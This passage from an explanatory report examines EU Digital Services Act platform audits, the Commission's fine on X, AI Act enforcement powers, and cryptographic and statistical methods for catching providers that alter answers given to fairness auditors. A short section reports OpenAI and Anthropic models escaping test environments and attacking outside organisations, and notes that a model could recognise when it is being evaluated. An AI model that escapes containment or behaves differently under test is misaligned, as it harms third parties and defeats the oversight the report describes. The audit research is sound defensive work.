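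The 2026 reports began to appear in late November, but some platforms have not yet published theirs. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

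### How auditors tested TikTok's recommendations

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the tests in the 2024 audits of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. One obligation they examined requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering recommendations to let users choose between them at any time.

KPMG audited TikTok on this obligation by trying to determine whether choosing an option changed the recommendations as it should throughout the audit period. TikTok changed its systems repeatedly during that time, and KPMG "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes". Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they acknowledged such limits.

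EY did an easier check at Facebook and Instagram, where it confirmed that the option existed and that users could find it easily. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the user's choice affected them, but the public report does not give the size of the effect. All three platforms received positive conclusions. TikTok therefore did worse at least partly because its auditor asked a harder question and admitted that it could not answer it.

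The tests on advertising had similar gaps. Platforms must not use profiling to target ads at people they know with "reasonable certainty" to be minors. In its Meta audit, EY based this certainty on the age that users had stated, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. In its YouTube audit, EY reported that the system separated minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but EY published no error rate.

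Platforms also may not target ads using sensitive data such as health or political opinions. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads that used forbidden keywords. This test can't detect advertisers that reach the same people through their behaviour, for example by targeting users who watch many videos about an illness.

Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors also simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. Auditors could use accounts that behave like teenagers to check whether the ads shown follow each account's interests, whatever the platform's policy is. But platforms look for automated accounts to remove them, so they might recognise the auditor's too.

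The comparison relies on the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and Solarova and colleagues could not check whether the auditors did everything they described.

### Whose standards and whose evidence?

The main criticism of the audits is that platforms supply both the standard and much of the evidence. The accounting firm BDO's audit of X, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. EY's first audit of YouTube, published by Google (2024), lists the obligations that Google's management had determined it met.

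An auditor can agree that a company has met its own benchmark without knowing whether the benchmark is high enough. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how the auditors of eight platforms checked whether influencers could label their advertising. The auditors interpreted the obligation differently and tested it with different rigour, but they found every platform compliant.

The evidence can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives users for its recommendations. Even when accounts had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34% of the videos they saw by saying that they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on such explanations would have been misled. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that doubts about platforms' own data had led to the calls for independent verification.

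Auditors reply that the law is vague. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessment to the broad and subjective wording of the obligations, and asks for more guidance. The Commission's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but leave auditors to judge what qualifies. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid rules would not suit platforms that differ so much and change so quickly.

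The Commission can give more specific guidance, as it did in July 2025 with its guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own measures with these guidelines, which gives auditors a benchmark that the platform did not write. Auditors still need good evidence that the measures work.

### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting (2024), was much more critical than its competitors. It worked from March to August 2024 and was the only auditor that year to reach negative conclusions about a platform's compliance with its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. According to Albert, the firm found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told the auditor that a separate assessment of data risks existed but failed to produce it.

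In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. As Albert recounts, X argued that the law was uncertain, the Commission was still investigating, and the Commission's decision might contradict FTI's findings.

X then hired BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. The coalition reasons that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows auditors to abstain for this reason. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

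BDO audited X's compliance with 75 obligations and gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. For another 14, such as rules on disputes that had not arisen, it examined only how X had designed its processes. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten because of the Commission's investigations. Those ten included the obligations on which FTI had given negative conclusions. BDO therefore gave a negative overall opinion, but wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments.

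We don't know why X changed auditors. It was one of only two platforms to do so that year, and it could have predicted that BDO would follow the coalition's advice. In Gujarat, the audits failed partly because factories could replace a strict auditor. But a strict auditor doesn't always lose its client, since Pornhub kept FTI after a negative conclusion.

### What the Commission found at X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. Its announcement, reproduced by EU Reporter, identified three breaches:

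- X sold blue checkmarks that suggested it had verified an account, without meaningfully checking who was behind it.
- Its public database of ads was incomplete and hard to use.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted to study public data from the platform.

BDO had abstained on all three obligations. FTI could not have given the Commission an early warning either, because the Commission began its investigation in December 2023, three months before FTI started work. X cited the independent auditor's conclusions in defence of its ad database, but the European Commission (2026) considered this argument in its full decision and still found a breach.

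X is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Auditors had also abstained in other areas where the Commission later took action. In 2024, KPMG gave no opinion on whether TikTok did enough to protect minors. In July 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to do so (MediaPost, *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress's auditor reached no conclusion on how the company managed risks to society, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

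This pattern doesn't prove that the auditors would have missed the problems. If they abstain wherever the Commission is investigating, its later findings will usually concern obligations on which they gave no conclusion. One auditor in the 2025 round did give a negative conclusion on infinite scroll and time-limited offers, for a platform that KPMG does not name. The following July, the Commission objected to infinite scrolling on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

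But abstaining removes the second opinion where it would be most useful. A platform under investigation can also receive a better-looking audit than one the Commission has left alone, because the results omit the obligations where its compliance is most in doubt.

### The Commission's powers to investigate

The Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect a platform's offices. It can require access to databases and algorithms and an explanation of how they work. It can impose fines of up to 1% of annual turnover for misleading answers. Unlike an auditor, the Commission does not depend on the platform for next year's contract.

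These powers take time to use. KPMG reports that by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations based on the answers. It had closed three, one with the fine against X and two with binding promises from the platform. The X decision took two years, and the Commission was still investigating X's management of risks to society.

Like other announced checks, a formal request or inspection lets the platform improve its behaviour from then on. Existing internal records are harder to change. If the Commission asks for emails and test results from the previous year, the platform would have to hide or falsify them to mislead it, at the risk of a further penalty.

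The Act also gives outside researchers two ways to examine platforms. Those who study risks to society can collect a platform's public data, and they can apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data. Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The Commission's detailed rules for such requests took effect in October 2025.

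Researchers who apply for private data tell the platform who they are and why they want to study it, and the platform prepares the dataset. Public data is therefore a valuable check, as it was when Fabio Giglietto discovered the missing Facebook users. X's terms of service made such checks harder by prohibiting researchers from collecting public data independently, including with automated tools.

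The 2025 audits contained no negative conclusions on researchers' access to data. That October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking the rules on this access, and in December it fined X for breaking them. KPMG explains that auditors did little testing in this area and abstained in some cases because of the investigations. A reader who saw only that there were no negative conclusions could easily have thought that researchers were getting the data they needed.

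### The AI Act and the escaped agents

A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It does not require a yearly outside audit of these models, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or with independent experts. The office can request access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

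The provider will know about such an evaluation in advance, because a request for access must state its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office may first talk to the provider about its internal tests. Source code and internal documents would help the office check whether it was testing the model that the public uses, but they would not stop the model from recognising the test.

The first major cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal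 investigations, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers questioned whether the Act applied, since the incidents occurred during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

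The wording of the exemption can be argued either way. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the companies that the models attacked were real. But the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their models to stay inside the test environment. The exemption is also harder to claim if a model was already on sale when the company tested it.

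If the companies' interpretation prevails, the AI Office may have little power over a model until it is released, even if the model can already do damage outside the laboratory. The Commission would then depend on companies to disclose such incidents voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A broader interpretation would let the Commission investigate earlier, but might make companies more cautious about what they disclose.

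## Checking a provider's answers against data it has not seen

The European Commission can demand source code and internal records, but most auditors have only the answers the provider gives them. They can still compare those answers with information from other sources, as Fabio Giglietto did when he found that Facebook's data for researchers did not match its published report. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, whose 2025 paper describes audits as a game, worked out when such a comparison can expose a dishonest provider.

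### Are the answers fair, and are they honest?

In the game, the auditor first sends the provider an audit set. The provider runs its real model on it and, if the result looks unfair, changes some answers before returning them. The auditor then checks whether the answers are fair, meaning that the demographic parity gap is acceptable, and whether they are honest, meaning that users would get the same answers.

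The auditor can calculate the gap from the answers alone. Honesty is harder to check, because the auditor never sees the real model and can only judge whether an honest provider could plausibly have given these answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the auditor's prior as the set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect, given what they know about the task. For example, an auditor of a content filter may have a collection of posts that any competent filter would allow. A filter that blocks many of them is outside the set.

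The paper assumes that this set always includes an honest provider's model, so the auditor never accuses an honest provider. It also assumes that the set includes at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor would know that the provider was unfair without asking any questions.

The rules favour the provider by giving it information that real providers often lack. It can tell that every question comes from the auditor, and it sees all the questions before it answers any.

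### Why a public benchmark can't expose a strategic provider

If the provider knows the auditor's prior, it can look for a model that is both plausible and fair, since it also knows the fairness measure. The second assumption guarantees that such a model exists. The provider can then pass both checks by answering the audit with that model, while its users continue to get the real one. This proof holds however many questions the auditor asks.

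An auditor who compares a hiring tool's answers with a public benchmark is in this position, because the provider can study the benchmark too. The same is true of an auditor whose expectations come from the type of model the provider declared before the audit. Public benchmarks can still reveal faults in an honest or unprepared provider's system, but a good result on one is no evidence that a strategic provider is telling the truth.

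### Private reference data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors collect and label their own dataset and keep it secret. The auditor measures how often the provider's answers disagree with the labels. If this error rate is above a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the provider has altered its answers; otherwise, the answers are considered plausible. If the provider can't see the labels, its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as possible.

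The earlier hiring example illustrates the trade-off in setting the threshold. The provider reduced the gap between 100 men and 100 women from 0.15 to 0.05 by changing ten women's rejections to recommendations. Suppose the auditor knows the right decision for every applicant, and the real tool is wrong 12% of the time, or about 24 times in 200. If all ten rejections were correct, the changes add ten errors and raise the error rate to about 17%.

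| Applicants in the audit set | Error threshold | Chance of accusing an honest provider | Chance of catching the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 8% | 77% |
| 200 | 20% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 15% | under 0.1% | over 99% |

With 200 applicants, the auditor must either risk false accusations or miss most of the manipulation. With 2,000, the provider has to change 100 answers to produce the same gap, and random variation matters much less.

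A larger audit set helps only if the changed answers are wrong. If the tool had wrongly rejected five of the ten women, the changes would correct five errors and add five new ones. The error rate would stay at 12%, so the auditor could not detect the changes by comparing the answers with the labels.

The paper proves a more general version of this. If the correct labels give both groups the same rate of favourable decisions, the chance of detecting the provider's best manipulation is zero, because making the answers fairer never moves them further from the labels. The check is weakest when the groups are equally qualified and the tool still favours one of them, which is when unequal treatment is hardest to defend. It works better when the labels give the groups different rates, since the provider has to contradict more labels to look fair.

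### How much unfairness stayed hidden

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first contains US census records from Minnesota in 2018. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees (which combine many small trees) on these records to predict whether people aged 16 to 90 had a job, then compared the results for white people with those for everyone else. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. A small neural network predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and they compared the results for men and women.

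The researchers simulated a dishonest provider by applying four existing methods for making models fairer only to the answers in the audit. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was all of the original unfairness. Even the honest models disagreed with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task and the model, so no single threshold would suit every audit.

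The researchers then set the threshold for each task at the error rate of the best model they could train. This threshold is strict, because an honest provider with a slightly worse model could fail. They increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 questions and measured how much unfairness the provider could hide without exceeding the threshold. For smile recognition, the amount fell towards zero. In the other cases they reported, including both models of employment, the provider could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits.

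Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a tight threshold. Whether somebody has a job is much harder to predict from census data, so altered answers can pass for ordinary mistakes. Many of the outcomes regulators care about, such as who will repay a loan, are also hard to predict. An auditor could run the same kind of simulation before a real audit to learn how large a gap the check might miss.

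### Flexible models and changes after the audit

A provider can also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the new model must give the same answers on the audit set, because the auditor could ask those questions again. How much else the provider can change depends on the model's capacity, which is its ability to fit any pattern of labels, even a random one. A high-capacity model can memorise the audited answers and answer other questions differently, while a low-capacity model can't change its other answers much without also changing the audited ones.

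If a model can fit every possible pattern, one answer gives the auditor no information about the next. Godinot and colleagues prove that no strategy for choosing questions then works better than drawing them at random with the right number from each group. After the audit, the provider can still move the demographic parity gap anywhere within a range of

width = 2 − (share of group A audited) − (share of group B audited)

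The gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the widest possible range is 2. An auditor who audits 10% of each group narrows that range only to 1.8. To reach the ends of this narrower range, the provider would have to decide almost every unaudited case by group membership alone, which would ruin most products.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the gap can grow even if the auditor chooses the best possible questions. For two groups of equal size, the answer is

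increase in the gap = (N − B) ÷ (size of each group)

N is the number of decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, and B is the number of questions the auditor can ask. In the hiring example, the provider could widen the gap by rejecting the 45 women it had recommended and recommending the 40 men it had rejected, so N is 85. If the auditor can check 50 of these decisions, 35 remain and the gap can grow by 0.35, from 0.15 to 0.50. This is also a worst case, since few companies want to discriminate as much as possible. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, ordinary models allowed smaller increases than the formula gives, but larger audits did not eliminate the increases.

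Godinot and colleagues tested about 500 configurations of four types of model on data about students' exam results, criminal reoffending and income. In all three datasets, models with higher capacity left the provider more room to change the gap after an audit of 10% of the data. Choosing the configuration that was hardest to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were two types of model on the students' data, which covered only 395 people. These figures measure only the effect of choosing a flexible configuration, and switching to a more discriminatory model after the audit could reduce accuracy more.

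The configurations that best predicted reoffending and income were easy to audit. A provider that only wants accuracy may therefore choose an auditable model anyway, but a strategic provider can avoid one with little loss of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that let them verify a model's properties. New questions could also reveal that a provider has switched models when the old ones can't, but only if the provider answers them with the model its users get.

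### Comparing the official interface with what users see

An auditor can use private labels to check whether answers are correct, but mainly wants to know which answers users receive. In a two-source audit, the auditor collects the same information through the official interface and as an ordinary user, then compares the two. This needs no correct labels, and it can expose altered answers even when they are more accurate than the ones users receive. Auditors still need the official interface because user-side data is usually slow or expensive to collect, so they use a smaller user-side dataset to check a larger official one.

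Researchers have made such comparisons with TikTok's research API, which gives approved academics data on videos and accounts. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, looked up videos from data that users had donated. The API returned nothing for one video in eight. AI Forensics, the non-profit behind the study, reports in its summary, *Tiktok's Research API* (2025), that the missing videos included some from Taylor Swift and major news outlets, as well as statements by TikTok's chief executive with more than 30 million views. Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the margin of error*, compared the API with TikTok's website on video availability and on the numbers of views, likes, shares and comments.

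Some gaps have ordinary explanations. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the API delivered at most 65% of the videos requested, and that TikTok attributes such shortfalls in its documentation to private or deleted videos. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) notes that the API also can't return videos from Canada. According to *WhichTok?* (2026), the API works independently of user accounts, so its results are not personalised. A researcher who compares API results with a user's feed should therefore expect differences even if TikTok is honest.

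Deletion and privacy settings can hardly explain why popular public statements by the company's chief executive were missing. But comparing two sources can show only that they disagree, and the auditor needs other evidence to find out why.

### When 3 of 100 paired answers differ

Suppose an auditor submits applications from 50 men and 50 women to a hiring tool, once through the official interface and once as ordinary applicants. The tool gives the same answer both times for 97 people. The other three are women, whom it recommends through the official interface but rejects when they apply as ordinary applicants.

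Each of these differences changes the women's selection rate by 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02, so the three together change the gap by 0.06. If ordinary applicants face a gap of 0.10, the official answers show a gap of only 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, the three altered answers are enough to turn a fail into a pass.

Differences between the answers from the official interface and the public version are not enough to prove that the provider cheated. The provider may have updated the software between the two submissions, or be testing a new version on some users. The model's answers may also be partly random, or depend on the account's location and history. The auditor can first submit the same applications twice as an ordinary user to see how much the public version's answers vary. If about three answers in 100 change, and the official interface differs from the public version by a similar amount, the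 difference is no larger than the public version's own variation. Submitting each application to both at the same moment, from similar accounts, removes some of the other explanations, and a dated record of software changes would help with the rest.

The direction of the differences also matters. If they were random and equally likely to widen or narrow the gap, all three would narrow it one time in eight, far too often to justify an accusation. But suppose the auditor collects 1,000 pairs and finds 30 differences, 24 of which narrow the gap. Chance alone would favour the provider at least this strongly in fewer than one in 1,000 such audits. Even then, the provider might have made the tool fairer and installed the new version on the official interface first, so the auditor should ask for an explanation and check whether ordinary users get the improvement.

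Small user-side samples can easily miss the problem. If the auditor could collect only 20 randomly chosen answers out of the 100 as an ordinary user, they would miss all three differences about half the time.

### Labels, secrecy and legal access

An auditor with private reference data has to get the labels right. If the hiring tool is wrong about 12% of applicants and the auditor independently mislabels 5%, they will disagree in

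0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.158

of cases, and an honest provider will probably fail a threshold of 15%. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), which studies safety audits of platforms, recommends estimating the labelling error from a sample and including a cautious allowance for it in the audit's guarantee. In the hiring example, such an allowance would mean a higher threshold, which protects honest providers but also gives dishonest ones more room. For some decisions it is unclear what a correct label would be. Labels taken from an employer's past hiring may contain the same bias that the audit is supposed to find.

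The data also has to stay secret, which is difficult if the auditor uses it more than once. The provider never sees the labels, but it sees the questions during the first audit and can label them itself before the next one. The reference data is then nearly as predictable as a public benchmark. Using new data for every audit avoids this but costs more. Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026 to hide the questions with cryptography instead.

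Two-source audits depend less on secret labels but need a lawful way to see what users see. *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* (Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the right to public data under the Digital Services Act extends to researchers at civil society organisations. But if a platform provides that data only through its own API, researchers still have just one source. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) describes restrictions on who can use these APIs and what they can publish. Researchers could collect data from the website instead, unless the platform's terms forbid it, as X's did. Data donated by users avoids some of these obstacles, although the people who volunteer may not be typical.

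Hiring software is even harder to check, because it has no public website where an auditor can look up its decisions. Auditors could submit invented applications, but this may break the employer's terms and waste its recruiters' time. They could also ask real applicants to share their results, but few applicants learn what score the software gave them.

Both kinds of check also rely on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a provider that cheats with an auditor's help, much as factories in Gujarat did. It proposes that several auditors report over many rounds, so that the honest auditors can compare each new report with earlier ones.

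## Hiding which questions count in the audit

Private reference data protects an audit only until the provider has seen the questions. To get around this, Godinot and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that the provider answer many more questions than the auditor needs, without ever learning which answers the auditor read. The provider does not have to change its model or how it trains the model.

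### How the protocol works

The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate questions. Either side can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until it resembles the cases the system normally handles. For a hiring tool, the set might contain 2,000 job applications.

The provider then runs its model on all 2,000 and commits to the answers by sending the auditor a short digital fingerprint of them. After that, it can't change an answer without the auditor noticing.

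Finally, the auditor draws an audit set at random, say 400 of the 2,000 questions, and calculates the demographic parity gap from the answers. The auditor reads those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for taking an entry from somebody else's database without revealing which one. Drawing the questions at random also makes it harder for the provider to complain that the auditor picked cases to make it look bad.

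### Reading an answer in secret

The simplest way to keep the provider from learning which entry the auditor wants is to have it hand over the whole database. But the auditor would then learn every answer, and many companies treat the model behind those answers as a trade secret.

The Ethereum Foundation's *A Sharded PIR Design* illustrates a common alternative. For each entry, the auditor sends the provider an encrypted number, which is 1 for the entry it wants and 0 for every other entry. The provider multiplies each number by the corresponding entry and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. The unwanted entries are multiplied by 0, so the total is the wanted entry in encrypted form, which only the auditor can decrypt.

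Suppose the provider has four answers and the auditor wants the third. Both sides know a list of random public numbers. The auditor picks a secret number, here 7, multiplies each public number by 7, and adds a small random error. For the wanted answer only, the auditor also adds 100. Both sides keep only the last three digits of each result.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
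| Provider's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public number | 123 | 458 | 311 | 672 |
| Public number × 7 | 861 | 206 | 177 | 704 |
| Random error | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Extra for the wanted answer | 0 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Number sent to the provider | 862 | 204 | 279 | 703 |

The provider multiplies the numbers it receives by its answers and gets 862 + 279 + 703 = 1,844, or 844. Before the audit, it did the same sum with the public numbers, 123 + 311 + 672 = 1,106, and gave the auditor the result, 106. The auditor now calculates 106 × 7 = 742 and subtracts this from 844. The result, 102, is close to 100, so the third answer is 1. If the answer had been 0, the result would have been close to 0.

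The provider sees only 862, 204, 279 and 703, which look random. It could find a one-digit secret by trying every digit. But real systems use about a thousand secret numbers, and the random errors then make the problem too hard for any known method to solve.

The provider has to process every entry, because skipping one would reveal that the auditor did not want it. Private retrieval is therefore slower than an ordinary lookup, but it has become fast enough for many uses. SimplePIR, which Henzinger and colleagues introduced in *One Server for the Price of Two*, needs less than one multiplication and one addition for each byte of the database.

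Godinot and colleagues use an extension of this method from *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024). It lets the auditor check that every reply is consistent with the answers the provider fixed at the start. Without this check, a dishonest provider could change its answers between reads, or work out from the auditor's reactions which ones the auditor had read. The check increases the traffic for each read by 13% to 50%.

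Reading the answers takes little time or data traffic. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, so a database of 128 kibibytes holds about a million of them. In the measurements by Godinot and colleagues, reading one answer from a database that size took about 1 millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic, so 400 reads would take less than half a second. A read from an 8-gibibyte database took 3.6 seconds. These figures exclude preparation, which de Castro and Lee report takes roughly 200 seconds on a single processor core for an 8-gigabyte database. Whoever reads the database also has to store about 800 megabytes. For most audits, the main burden is probably running the model on all the extra candidates.

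Godinot and colleagues say the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers in the audit set, but private retrieval does not normally guarantee this, because it protects the reader and not the owner of the database. In the version they use, the provider arranges its answers in a table and each reply contains a whole column, so the auditor can also decrypt some answers from outside the audit set. These extra answers would be useful to the auditor, but a company worried about its trade secrets may object.

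### How many answers the provider must alter

Suppose the audit set contains 200 men and 200 women, and the gap exceeds the auditor's tolerance by 0.01. In an ordinary audit, the provider knows all 400 questions. Each altered answer changes one group's rate by 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005, so altering two is enough to pass. The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is

altered answers = (gap − tolerance) × (size of the smaller group in the audit set)

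The auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are audit questions whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source, for example from asking the same question as an ordinary user. Let k be the number of canaries and q their effectiveness, meaning the chance that the provider can't tell a canary from any other question. If the auditor raises the alarm as soon as one canary has the wrong answer,

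chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers altered)^k

With five canaries and an effectiveness of 0.8, the chance of detecting two altered answers among 400 is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.005)⁵, or about 2%.

When the provider doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will read, it has to make all 2,000 look fair. A random sample can have a larger gap than the full set, so a provider that wants to be almost sure of passing must reduce the gap to below the tolerance by a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of alterations is enough:

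altered answers = (gap − tolerance + margin) × (size of the smaller group in the candidate set)

margin = √(2 × ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ (size of the smaller group in the audit set))

Here δ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts. To pass with 95% probability, the provider sets δ to 0.05, which gives a margin of about 0.209. If the candidates include 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the provider alters (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. That is 11% of the candidate set, and five canaries have a 37% chance of detecting the changes.

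### What a less cautious provider would do

The rise from 2% to 37% overstates the benefit, because the theorem gives a number of alterations that is sufficient for the provider but may be more than it needs. The theorem's margin allows for the worst possible sampling error. In an appendix, Godinot and colleagues account for the auditor sampling a fifth of all candidates, which reduces the number of alterations from 220 to 198.

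The usual bell-curve approximation gives a much smaller number. If about half of all decisions are favourable, a margin of 0.074 is enough for a 95% chance of passing, and the provider has to alter only about 84 answers. A provider that accepts roughly even odds of passing needs no margin and alters 10 answers in 2,000, the same share as 2 in 400.

| Audit and provider's aim | Altered answers | Share | Chance that five canaries detect it |
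|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, certain to pass | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden questions, about even odds | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden questions, 95%, bell-curve estimate | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 16% |
| Hidden questions, 95%, refined theorem | 198 of 2,000 | 9.9% | 34% |
| Hidden questions, 95%, main theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |

All of the improvement in detection therefore comes from the safety margin, but the protocol still makes the provider's choice harder. In an ordinary audit, two alterations guarantee a pass at little risk. When the provider doesn't know which questions count, it can keep the risk of detection at 2% only by failing the audit about half the time. In this example, that is hardly better than being honest, because an honest provider only 0.01 over the tolerance would pass about 40% of such audits by luck.

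The figure of 220 also requires a very lenient auditor. To reduce the gap to 0.209 below the tolerance, the provider needs a tolerance of at least 0.209. With a tolerance of 0.05, as in the earlier hiring example, the most it can do is remove the gap completely. This takes 60 alterations, which five canaries would detect 11% of the time. Even then, the provider would pass only about 74% of the time, as would an honest provider with a perfectly fair tool, because the gap in a sample of 400 often exceeds 0.05 by chance.

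A larger audit set makes the audit more accurate and fairer to honest providers, but it also reduces the margin that a dishonest provider needs. If the auditor reads 10,000 of 50,000 answers, the main theorem gives a margin of 0.042. The provider then alters 2.6% of the answers, and the chance of detection with five canaries falls from 37% to 10%, so the auditor needs more canaries.

Enlarging the candidate set alone does not solve this. With 20,000 candidates instead of 2,000, the provider has to alter ten times as many answers, but these are still 11% of the total, so a canary is no more likely to be among them. More canaries would help, but each requires an answer from another source. For a 90% chance of catching a provider that alters 0.5% of its answers, the auditor would need about 575 canaries. An auditor with that many answers from ordinary use could measure the gap directly.

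### Results for credit, reoffending and hate speech

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets: records of credit card customers and whether they defaulted, COMPAS records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, and HateDay, a collection of tweets for research on hate speech. They trained decision-tree models on each dataset and measured the gap between groups. They then assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap and pass the hidden audit with a probability of 80%. They calculated the detection rates from the canary formula, with q at 0.8, rather than by counting caught providers.

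With 50 canaries, the results were:

| Dataset and groups | Original gap | Altered answers, ordinary → hidden | Chance of detection, ordinary → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 38 → 152 | 20% → 36% |
| Credit, education | 0.044 | 27 → 107 | 15% → 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.009 | 14 → 56 | 8% → 15% |
| Credit, age | 0.027 | 34 → 134 | 18% → 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 → 79 | 44% → 68% |
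| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 → 156 | 68% → 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 → 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

The number of altered answers roughly quadruples, but the candidate sets are twice as large as the audit sets, so the share of altered answers only doubles. This doubling follows from the set-up, because the tolerance is smaller than the safety margin in all seven cases and the provider therefore can't reach the target in the theorem. Godinot and colleagues assume that it then removes the whole gap instead of half of it. A provider that removed only the required half would alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would be no more likely to detect it.

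Detection works best for race in COMPAS, where there was the most unfairness to hide, but with five canaries instead of 50, the chance of detection there is only 21%. For HateDay, even 50 canaries are almost useless, because the gap is tiny and the smallest language group makes up only 8% of the candidates. The auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for a 50% chance of detection.

These audits are generally weak when a group is small, because altering a few answers is enough to change that group's rate. Godinot and colleagues recommend choosing a sample in which every group is well represented. They also suggest that the auditor could ask for the smallest group's answers first. The provider would then have to make its remaining alterations in the larger group, where it takes more of them to change the rate. The auditor would have to do this without revealing which questions count.

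Their rule of raising the alarm after a single wrong canary is also too strict for many real systems. If ordinary updates and randomness change 1% of an honest provider's answers, the rule will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time with five canaries and about 39% of the time with 50. The auditor would therefore need a higher threshold, which would reduce the detection rates in the table.

### Hidden questions in a visible audit

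The provider knows it is being audited, even if it doesn't know which answers count. It could therefore label the whole candidate set with a different model from the one its users get. Private retrieval would still hide which answers the auditor selected, but the auditor would receive a fair sample of the substitute model's answers.

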